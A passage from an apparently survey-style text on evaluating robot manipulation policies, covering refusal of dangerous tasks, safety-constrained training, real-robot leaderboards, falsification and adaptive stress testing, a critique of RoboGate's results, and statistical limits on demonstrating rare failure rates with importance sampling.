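Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each run went, counting an "attempt" when the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object and a "commit" when the arm or the object reached a position just before the point of no return. When the task was to insert something into a power outlet, the NORA policy completed 34% of runs and committed in 62%, while the VLA-Adapter policy completed 36% and committed in 46%. NORA looks slightly safer by completed runs only because it failed more often after committing.

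The same pattern appeared in tests on a real arm, with a soft dummy in place of the baby and an operator ready to press the emergency stop. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, across five kinds of task with 100 trials per condition. This is alarming but unsurprising, since the policy's training data contained no examples of refusing.

Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm approaches, stops and returns to its resting position. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell to 0.4%, and safe ones stayed about the same at 47.4%. In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks, mostly where the twins were hard to tell apart.

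They also tried leaving the policy unchanged and using a separate vision-language model to block dangerous actions. On average, it caught 77% of dangerous cases and wrongly blocked 10% of safe ones. It missed every threat to property, a category that includes the loss of personal belongings.

One limitation is that the twins differ in their instructions as well as their objects. The same vision-language model caught 92% of the dangerous cases from the instructions alone, though it also wrongly blocked 25% of the safe ones. A harder test would keep the instruction fixed, for example "put it on the counter", and change only whether something on the counter is hot.

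### Whether trained caution survives a change of scene

A robot can also do damage on the way to finishing a harmless task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, measured this with a simulated mobile robot that finds objects in a home, picks them up, or does both. The robot incurs one point of cost at each step that breaks a safety rule. The rules cover five hazards:

- getting stuck in corners
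- hitting obstacles that have gone out of view
- damaging fragile things nearby
- toppling precariously placed objects
- touching dangerous equipment

The policy was trained to succeed as often as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. The training program subtracts λ × cost from the reward for success and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the average cost exceeds the limit so that violations reduce the reward more. The limit was 20% of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a similar policy trained only to succeed. Across the three tasks, the new policy's total cost was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often.

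The team then changed colours, lighting and surface materials to see whether the caution would persist. The table gives the average cost per run.

| Scene | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.98 |
| New colours | 3.10 | 1.82 | 15.34 |
| New lighting | 2.49 | 0.69 | 8.52 |
| New materials | 2.98 | 0.64 | 8.24 |
| All three | 3.21 | 0.41 | 12.50 |
| FLaRe, unchanged scene | 12.36 | 7.08 | 43.36 |

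(The paper's main results give 8.08 for the first figure in the last column.)

Zhang and colleagues call the effect limited, and average success fell by at most about four percentage points. But new colours raised the safety cost of picking things up to five times its original level, and all three changes together raised the cost of finding an object by 73%. These costs were still well below FLaRe's in an unchanged scene, so much of the caution remained. The changes affect only appearance, though, and the policies in LIBERO-Plus coped much better with new lighting and backgrounds than with a moved camera or a new starting pose.

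A second, more reassuring test used tasks that no policy could complete, because a robot that can't make progress may start moving clumsily. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68, but the safety-trained policy's was only 2.20.

The cost is a crude measure of harm, because bumping a door counts as much as knocking a knife off a table. A limit on the average cost also allows an occasional very bad run. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training discourages violations but provides nothing to prevent them once the robot is at work. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate which states are safe and teaches the policy to recover when it nears an unsafe one. It reports costs 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, but its estimate of what is safe is also learned and can be wrong.

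### Trials on real robots

A single laboratory can set up only a limited number of scenes for real robots. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) spread the testing across seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chooses a scene and a task, then runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

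A program turns these preferences into a ranking. In the standard method, each policy has an ability, a or b, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a−b))

The program finds the abilities that best fit all the results. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because a task that is trivial for both policies gives little evidence of which is better.

Evaluators compared seven policies in pairs, 612 times. After each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and ranked the policies by average progress score to get a reference ranking. The paired comparisons matched this ranking better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The test somewhat favored the paired comparisons, because the reference ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators.

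RoboArena also doesn't measure safety. When two policies made equal progress, evaluators sometimes preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently, but that policy could be more dangerous near a person. RoboArena can't easily show why a policy fails either, because everything about the scene changes between comparisons. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests to find the cause.

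### Real and simulated rankings

LIBERO scores are poor predictors of how well policies perform on real robots. *PolaRiS* (2025) compared policies that nearly all scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO and found that their real-world performance ranged from very good to very bad.

Newer simulated benchmarks agree better with RoboArena. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects, where 1 means an identical order. *MESA* (2026) matched RoboArena's order except for one pair of policies. *RoboLab* matched it exactly, but for only four policies, and a random order would match one time in 24. Including one very weak policy can also make the agreement look stronger than it is. *AnyRank* (2026) found a high correlation between its predictions and real results, but with the worst policy left out, the predictions were little help in ranking the rest.

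The leaderboards disagree more about the leading policies. In June 2026, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that Spirit v1.6 led RoboArena with 1,924 points, ahead of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 and DreamZero with 1,763. If the points follow the Elo scale used in chess, the leader would win only about 56% of its comparisons with the runner-up. π0.5 was outside RoboArena's top three, but it is ahead of DreamZero on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, with 28.0% against 25.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

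A robotics researcher's blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, compared three leaderboards and found that they did not agree on which policy is best. It also describes how some teams gamed RoboArena by volunteering to judge pairs of policies but often leaving their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena now marks policies that have had few trials.

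Simulated and real rankings can also differ because of a fault in the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested five policies in the RoboTwin simulator, and the policy that ranked first there ranked fourth on a real robot. After the researchers fixed errors in how the simulator handled contact, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Some of that agreement may be luck, because each policy had only 30 real trials and two policies were one success apart in those trials.

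### Do the changes resemble real use?

Researchers choose which conditions a benchmark changes, and these may not match what a robot meets at work. The overall score also doesn't reflect how often a robot will meet each condition. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate averages about 91% under new lighting and backgrounds, but 44% with moved cameras and new starting poses. Its overall score of 69.6% would be too low an estimate for a warehouse with fixed cameras and changeable light, and too high for one where people keep bumping the camera.

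One approach is to test changes that occur in practice. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies conditions that differ when people set up the same robot in different places. On one suite, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.4% to 75.2% with a moved camera and to 89.6% with a moved base, but only to 97.4% with a different table height. An installer could use results like these to decide what to measure most carefully.

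Many tests under changed conditions don't have to be realistic, because they are experiments on which cues a policy uses. For example, engineers might give a warehouse robot the order "fdsgfdsgsd", which it would never receive in normal use. If the robot fetches the usual box anyway, the engineers know that it isn't using the words, and they can predict that it will bring the wrong box when two are on the shelf. The success rate on ordinary orders might not reveal this problem for months.

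This reply seems right, but it justifies only some uses of the benchmarks. Tests can show that a skill depends on the wrong cue, but not how often the robot will fail because of it, which depends on how often the cue is misleading at the site. A policy that passes may also depend on something the researchers never varied. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, starts from the fact that real surroundings vary without limit, and develops monitors that check a working policy for inconsistent movements or a lack of progress.

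## Searching for failures automatically

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus use a set of changes chosen before testing begins. A program can instead choose each new test based on the results so far, which usually finds failures in fewer runs.

Suppose the warehouse robot's arm holds every box up to some unknown limit between 0 and 30 kg and drops every heavier one. Eight tests at evenly spaced weights narrow the limit to a range of 3.3 kg. A tester who starts at 15 kg and halves the remaining range after each result can narrow it to 0.12 kg in eight tests. Most of the evenly spaced tests are wasted, because someone who has seen the arm hold 17 kg learns nothing from watching it hold 3 kg.

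A real robot's success rate usually falls gradually over a range of weights, and with eight factors the failure boundary is a curved surface instead of a single number. But, as with the states that PRISM sampled for the emergency stop, runs with a nearly certain result add little information.

### Spreading the first tests, then closing in

A search needs some initial results, and Latin hypercube sampling is a common way to choose the test conditions for them. It takes a range for each factor and a number of runs. Suppose a team has time for five runs and wants to vary box weight from 0 to 15 kg and light from 100 to 400 lux. A program divides the weights into five slices of 3 kg and the light levels into five slices of 60 lux. It picks a random value from each slice, shuffles both lists and pairs them. The result is five test conditions that together use every slice of both factors exactly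 once.

With 10,000 runs, the method tests the arm with 10,000 different weights. A grid over eight factors could include only three values of each, because four would take 65,536 runs. However, the method covers only a small share of the possible combinations. If each of the eight factors has ten bins, there are 100 million combinations of bins, and 10,000 runs can reach at most one in 10,000 of them. The method also treats factors as independent, though large boxes tend to be heavy.

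Boundary-focused sampling uses those results to place the next tests where successes and failures are both common. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a system for testing robot arms in simulation, divides each factor's range into ten bins and calculates the success rate in each. It keeps the parts of the range where 30–70% of runs succeeded, then draws a new Latin hypercube sample from them. This produces denser results around the failure boundary.

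Because the program averages over all the other factors, it can miss a boundary that depends on two factors at once. Suppose the gripper fails only when the object's weight is in the heaviest tenth of its range and the friction is in the lowest tenth. The success rate is then 90% in each of those two bins and 100% in the others, so no bin qualifies. The program would instead use ranges that Kim chose in advance.

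DNV uses a more flexible method based on a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes less computation to run. The surrogate predicts the results of untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program runs whichever test looks most informative, usually one near the predicted boundary, then updates the surrogate and repeats. DNV's researchers tried this on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The failures occupied a small region at the edge of the conditions that a simplified calculation had marked as safe.

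A surrogate can be wrong, especially when there are many factors, and the program may then avoid a region that is full of failures. DNV therefore draws some of the later tests from normal operating conditions, whatever the surrogate predicts.

### Turning a safety rule into a number

Falsification measures how close the robot came to breaking a safety rule, not just whether the run succeeded, and searches for conditions that make this margin as small as possible. Its inputs are a simulator, a range for each adjustable value and the safety rule written as a formula.

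One rule for the warehouse robot might be that its base, while moving, must stay at least 20 cm from every person. If d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest person at time t, the margin for a whole run is

ρ = min [d(t) − 0.20], taken over all times t when the base is moving

The robot kept the rule if the margin ρ is zero or more and broke it if ρ is negative. With several rules, testers can take the smallest margin, but they first have to put margins in centimetres and newtons on a common scale, and the scale they choose affects which test cases the search explores.

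Now suppose a worker steps out 1.2 metres in front of the robot and stands still. The robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second, its speed for dry floors, and it brakes when a command arrives from the server. The program can change the wireless delay and the floor's friction coefficient μ. It starts with easy conditions and tries one small change to each:

| Run | Delay | μ | Closest distance | Margin |
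|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 s | 0.6 | 86 cm | 66 cm |
| Lower friction | 0.1 s | 0.4 | 76 cm | 56 cm |
| Longer delay | 0.2 s | 0.6 | 71 cm | 51 cm |

The longer delay reduced the margin more, so the program keeps it and repeats the step from there. The next step takes the delay to 0.3 seconds, the limit of the ODD, so after that the program can only lower the friction. At μ = 0.2 the margin is −2 cm, which means the robot stops 18 cm from the worker on a slippery patch that it has mistaken for dry floor. The search took seven runs. The first six passed, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures could not have told which changes were bringing the robot closer to failing.

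A search like this can get stuck where every small change increases the margin, even if a much worse combination lies further away. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions simulated annealing as one alternative. It sometimes accepts a change that increases the margin, which can free the search. Such methods don't help with failures that occur without the margin shrinking first. The robot whose speed limit stopped working when its measured speed became NaN would have had a safe margin until it received that exact value.

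### Looking for the likeliest failure

Falsification also doesn't account for how likely the conditions are. Lee and colleagues point out that a search can almost always find a failure if it can arrange the surroundings freely. For example, it can make another car swerve into a driverless car's lane too late for any software to avoid a crash. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most probable failure instead.

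Its inputs are a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another person's movement. The method treats the environment as an opponent, controlled by a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator works out how the system responds. Among the runs that end in failure, the program looks for the one with the highest value of

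log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given the situation at that moment. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most probable sequence. The output is the likeliest path to failure that the program has found.

Suppose that in each half-second a worker near the robot keeps walking with probability 0.90, pauses with probability 0.08 and sidesteps with probability 0.02. In a five-second run, the probability that the worker sidesteps at one particular moment and otherwise keeps walking is 0.02 × 0.9⁹, or 0.77%. The probability that the worker pauses at two particular moments and otherwise keeps walking is 0.08² × 0.9⁸, or 0.28%. If both sequences end in a collision, the program should report the one with the sidestep because it is more likely, even though a single sidestep is rarer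 than a single pause.

Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They simulated encounters between two or three aircraft and searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

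The simulator modeled sensors, aircraft and pilots, and the search program could not access much of its internal state. The program therefore chose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the program could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. The team reported the failures to the developers, and ACAS X later became an international standard.

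The team also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Robot makers could do the same after retraining a policy, comparing it with the old version to find tasks that only the new version fails.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships and other maritime systems. The method suits control software that testers can't inspect, because the testing program needs only data on what happens in the simulator and whether it counts as a failure.

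The result depends on the probabilities the testers supply. If they underestimate how often workers sidestep, the program will rank sidestep collisions too low and may report a less important failure. Reporting only the most likely path can also leave out others that are almost as likely and have different causes.

### 30,000 simulated pick-and-place runs

Kim's RoboGate, published in March 2026, is a detailed example of boundary-focused sampling. The task is to pick up an object and put it down within 3 cm of a target, in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. The controller is a fixed script, not a learned policy. Kim varied eight factors:

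- friction, from 0.05 to 1.2
- the object's mass, from 0.05 to 2 kg
- how far its centre of mass is from the middle, from 0 to 0.4
- its size, from 2 to 12 cm
- error in the arm's joint positions, from 0 to 0.04 radians
- the number of obstacles, from 0 to 5
- the object's shape (box, cylinder, sphere or irregular)
- where the object lies and at what angle

The whole campaign took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

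| Sampling | Arm and gripper | Factors varied | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Franka Panda, two fingers | 8 | 10,000 | 33.3% |
| Uniform | UR5e, suction | 5 | 10,000 | 74.3% |
| Boundary-focused | Franka Panda, two fingers | 8 | 10,000 | 63.9% |

Only half of the 20,000 uniform runs varied all eight factors, so the two arms' success rates aren't directly comparable. In the boundary-focused stage, Kim used 30% of the runs to test slippery objects weighing at least half a kilogram, where he expected the success rate to fall most steeply.

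He then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns conditions into a probability of success P. With friction μ and mass m in kilograms, it is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

Kim defines the failure boundary as the conditions where P is 50%. The left side is then zero, and rearranging gives the friction that an object of mass m needs:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

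A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43. For a 1 kg object, Kim gives 0.62, but his formula gives 0.82 and predicts success in only 39% of runs at 0.62. Above about 1.4 kg, the formula requires more friction than he tested.

A 50% success boundary is also far too lax as an operating limit. Kim suggests using the arm only where friction is above 0.49, which is roughly where half the runs succeeded, but his own pass mark for deployment is 92%. By the same formula, the success rate for a 0.1 kg object reaches 92% only at a friction of 1.11, and the rate for a 0.5 kg object doesn't reach it at any friction he tested.

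To predict individual failures, Kim fitted a fuller model with all eight factors. Its AUC is 0.780, which means it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Kim attributes much of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 to random variation between runs, and estimates that even a perfectly calibrated model would reach only 0.85 to 0.90.

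A model fitted to the uniform runs alone scored 0.754. Kim attributes the improvement to the boundary-focused runs, but the uniform-only model had half as much data. He gives the same 0.754 for a comparison in which both methods supposedly had 20,000 runs. A fairer test would fit the two models to equal numbers of runs and score both on a separate set.

The most common type of failure changed with friction, which may be the most useful result. At low friction, the robot most often ran out of time, which Kim attributes to the gripper slipping repeatedly. Above a friction of about 0.77, the most common failure was a collision. Fitting grippier pads to raise the success rate might therefore make a larger share of the remaining failures dangerous.

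### From 97.65% to zero

Kim also tested seven VLAs in Isaac Sim on 68 scenarios. Twenty were ordinary, 15 were edge cases such as small or transparent objects, and ten were deliberately hard, with dim light, clutter or slippery surfaces. The other 23 varied the lighting, colours, positions or camera. The scripted controller completed all 68 and the VLAs completed none. One of the VLAs, a version of GR00T N1.6 with extra training on LIBERO, had scored 97.65% on LIBERO, which uses a different simulator, MuJoCo. Kim concludes that success on academic benchmarks doesn't predict readiness for deployment.

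That would fit the LIBERO-PRO results, but a score of zero in every case could also mean that the models received the wrong inputs or that the simulator processed their commands incorrectly. A policy that fails in clutter should still do better with an ordinary object in good light, and seven different models would normally get different scores.

In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected published models to standard benchmarks and found that setup errors can easily make a model fail. GR00T scored 0% on the SimplerEnv benchmark because the simulator didn't supply the gripper's position, which the model takes as an input. After the team added it, GR00T scored 59.7%. Mixing up commands that give a position with commands that give a change in position also produced a score of 0%.

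RoboGate's set-up gives some grounds for suspicion. Kim describes one overhead camera, but the LIBERO version of GR00T needs two. He writes that he kept the camera and scene the same in both tests, but also lists them among the differences. For another model, Octo-Small, he gives results of both 0 of 68 and 30.9%, but the second came from a program that imitated the model's expected behaviour.

A policy can still work after the simulator changes. In *SkillWeaver*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 only on demonstrations from Isaac Lab, a framework that runs on Isaac Sim, and it succeeded in 66.0% of runs on one LIBERO suite. Their training data was unusually varied, and they transferred the policy between simulators in the opposite direction from Kim. *UniLab* (2026) transferred policies for walking, dancing and flipping off a wall between two physics engines, and their success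 rate stayed at 100%. Those policies control a body's movement, a different problem from finding and grasping an object.

A third possibility is that the LIBERO-trained GR00T fails in almost any new scene. *GR00T N1.6*, by the robotics club ETHRC, reports that a LIBERO-trained version completed none of 54 runs with the same type of arm in RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. The physics engine is an unlikely cause because both benchmarks run on MuJoCo, according to the set-ups in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. But a faulty connection could explain this result too.

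Zhu and colleagues report a 0% success rate that is more convincing than Kim's. When they trained π0.5 only on LIBERO's own demonstrations and then moved the objects in one suite, it never succeeded. The same policy succeeded in 48.8% of runs with changed surroundings, so its inputs and commands clearly worked. Kim's test has no comparable check. The scripted controller's perfect score shows that the tasks were possible, but a script presumably needs neither camera images nor written instructions. Kim could rebuild one of LIBERO's training scenes in Isaac Sim, with the same cameras, and run GR00T there. If GR00T succeeded, he could reasonably attribute its failures elsewhere to the model.

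Until someone does this, the zero is good evidence that GR00T wasn't ready to work in Kim's set-up, but weak evidence about why. His advice to test a model in the setting where it will be used is sound whatever the reason, since a factory could make the same connection mistakes.

Kim's company, AgentAI, concludes more broadly that scale alone won't solve the problem, because models up to 260 times larger did no better, according to Asia Business Daily's *AgentAI's AI Robot Safety Verification Platform 'RoboGate' Featured on Global Academic Platforms*. But a missing camera could also explain that result, since larger models wouldn't do better without it either. The company plans to expand its business around RoboGate, so it has a commercial interest in the more alarming explanation.

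RoboGate also gives each model a confidence score out of 100. GR00T got 49, partly because it had no collisions, while a model called SmolVLA had 66 collisions and got 1. Having no collisions doesn't show that a model can do its task, because an arm that never moved would have none either.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The same Franka arm with the same script failed 66.7% of RoboGate's uniform runs and 36.1% of the boundary-focused ones. Both figures depend on how often Kim chose to test each condition, so neither is the failure rate a factory should expect. To estimate that rate, engineers would first have to reweight the results by how often each condition occurs in the factory, as with the warehouse robot's wet-floor runs.

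Many of the failures may also have the same cause, because a search tends to return to a weakness once it has found one. A hundred collisions at nearly the same friction and delay, for example, could have a single cause. Some failures may come from errors in the simulator. The number of distinct causes that engineers have confirmed is therefore more useful than the number of failed runs, although neither is a failure rate.

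A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. It may have got stuck, or it may not have been able to vary the dangerous condition. Lee and colleagues say that falsification generally can't prove the absence of failures, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that adaptive stress testing gives no guarantees. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model never breaks a rule, but engineers usually have to simplify the model of a large system first.

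Random tests without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds such tests into training for a cart that balances a pole and for a small drone. The program trains a policy on a set of scenarios, then tests it on new random ones. If the policy fails, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set and starts again. It stops only when the policy has passed enough random tests in a row.

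The new scenarios are essential because a policy trained on its past failures will probably pass those cases even if it still fails on similar ones. Curcio and colleagues spread the starting states evenly over a chosen region, and the limit applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way. A drone that spent most of its time near the edge of that region could have a failure rate above the limit.

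## Estimating how often rare failures happen

Curcio and colleagues stopped training once a policy had passed enough random tests in a row. The number needed depends on the failure rate the makers want to claim. For example, the warehouse team might want to show that its robot makes at most one dangerous contact in 100,000 handovers.

### What a clean record shows

If the robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

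(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a robot completes n handovers without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 clean handovers, they can claim that the robot fails at most once in 100. To claim at most one failure in 100,000 with the same confidence, they need 300,000 clean handovers. If each handover takes five minutes, one robot working day and night would need almost three years to complete them.

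The 95% means that a robot that misses the target has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. Even a robot four times safer than the target has a 53% chance of failing, because one dangerous contact in 300,000 handovers is enough to fail it. If the team's plan allows for one contact, the team needs about 474,000 handovers to support the same claim. If the team retrains the policy after a contact, the count goes back to zero.

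### Road miles and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

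That is the best case, because even very safe cars will eventually be in a fatal crash. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% below the rate for human drivers. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence, the company would need about 11 billion miles of driving, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. Testing the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million crash-free miles, about a month's driving, would show that the cars crash no more often than that. It would not show that they cause no more deaths, because their crashes could be more severe.

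A fleet of 3,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in five months, but a company with that many cars on the road has in effect already deployed them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short post to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) added that the miles count only if they are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving.

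Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

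Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs, measure how much the failure rate falls with each fix, and extrapolate. For one program whose failure rate had been measured over six fixes, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Another method is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours, and at least one of the three pairs will do so about once in 3 billion. But suppose joint failures happen once in 10 million hours because the programmers made similar mistakes. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would claim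 a failure rate several hundred times too low. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

This argument limits what testing can show, but some failure rates can still be measured. At 12 handovers an hour, the warehouse robot's target is one dangerous contact in about 8,300 hours, which falls within what Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise says that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding grade, but also notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

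### Testing the dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then reweighting the results. Suppose the warehouse robot has one known dangerous failure, which requires both a wet floor and a heavy load. The floor is wet in one handover in 1,000, the load is heavy in one in 100, and when both conditions are present, the robot fails 20% of the time. If the two conditions are independent, the failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 2 in a million. That is well within the target, but a tester who sampled conditions as often as they naturally occur would see, on average, one failure in every 500,000 runs.

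The tester can instead draw conditions from a different distribution and estimate the rate as

p̂ = (1/n) × [w(x₁)f(x₁) + w(x₂)f(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ)], where w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

xᵢ stands for the conditions in run i, and f is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. P(x) is the probability of those conditions in real use, and q(x) is their probability in the test plan. A failure under conditions that are 1,000 times as likely in the test plan as in real use therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

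Suppose the team makes the floor wet in half the runs and the load heavy in half, independently. This is what it should expect from 1,000 runs:

| Conditions | Share of real use | Share of tests | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, light load | 98.901% | 25% | 3.956 | 250 | 0 |
| Dry floor, heavy load | 0.999% | 25% | 0.03996 | 250 | 0 |
| Wet floor, light load | 0.099% | 25% | 0.00396 | 250 | 0 |
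| Wet floor, heavy load | 0.001% | 25% | 0.00004 | 250 | 50 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.00004/1,000, or 2 in a million, as it should be. To see 50 failures while sampling conditions in their natural proportions, the team would have needed 25 million runs.

One failure among the ordinary handovers in the table's top row would have added about 4 in 1,000 to the estimate, 2,000 times the current total. By the rule of three, 250 clean runs show only that the robot fails in at most 1.2% of ordinary handovers. The 1,000 runs therefore measure the known failure well, but they don't show that the robot meets its target overall. To show that, the team still needs about 300,000 clean handovers in ordinary conditions, or some other good reason to believe they are safe. This gap matters because failures can happen in ordinary conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous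 Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The runs that DNV's surrogate method draws from normal operation partly guard against this. If half the runs come from there, q is never less than half of P, so no weight can exceed 2. In the research behind the method, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, also derive an upper limit on the failure rate, because the usual formulas for counting failures don't work when some failures count for more than others. With 95% confidence,

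p ≤ p̂ + √(2V × ln 40/n) + 7W × ln 40/(3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight.

For an adaptive cruise control system, this limit approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary one. But for very rare failures, the last term dominates. With W = 2, that term is about 17/n, so showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 would take at least 1.7 million runs even if none failed, nearly six times as many as the rule of three requires. Importance sampling is much better for measuring known failures than for ruling out undiscovered ones.

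### When the conditions coincide

The estimate of 2 in a million assumed that wet floors and heavy loads are independent. Suppose instead that the lorries delivering heavy loads also bring in rainwater, so the two conditions coincide ten times as often, in one handover in 10,000. The floor is still wet in one handover in 1,000 and the load is still heavy in one in 100, but the failure rate is now 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000, which is twice the target. The same 1,000 tests would still produce about 50 failures, because the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

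The team can recalculate the weights without repeating the tests. The correct weight for a wet floor with a heavy load is now 0.0001/0.25, or 0.0004. Finding out that the old weight was wrong is harder, because it takes many records of floor and load together. At 125,000 handovers a year, the team should expect about one with both a wet floor and a heavy load if the conditions are independent, and about 12 if they aren't. A year of logs would probably be enough to tell which is true. A month of logs would show no such handover 35% of the time even if the higher figure were correct.

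Exposure data therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the tests themselves. A safety claim should state the source of its figures, how many hours they cover and which conditions the team assumed to be independent. It should also state what would happen if that assumption were wrong, which takes minutes to calculate. In this case, the calculation would suggest a cheap remedy, a rule against carrying heavy boxes while the floor is wet.

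### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

A real drive involves many cars, each making a new decision several times a second, so its weight is the product of many ratios. If a test plan makes each of 100 decisions slightly less likely than it really is, with a ratio of 1.1 each time, the weight is almost 14,000. A single crash with that weight could dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by changing the simulated traffic only at dangerous moments. Until one arises, the simulated cars drive as people do. A neural network then sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Every other decision keeps its natural probability, so its ratio is 1. Because nearly all driving is uneventful, the team trained the network only on the critical moments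 and discarded over 99% of the data.

On a simulated two-lane highway, this traffic caused a crash in about one test in 310, compared with one in 6 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates matched. To estimate the rate to within about 30%, the team needed 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The researchers then put a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. This reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, or about 100,000 times as many.

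Those figures count the tests but not the work of training the traffic. They also depend on training it properly. When Feng and colleagues used a more obvious training method, tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. They knew this because they had over 200 million simulated tests in natural traffic for comparison, but they could not check the track results that way. They also varied only the traffic and the road layout, not the weather.

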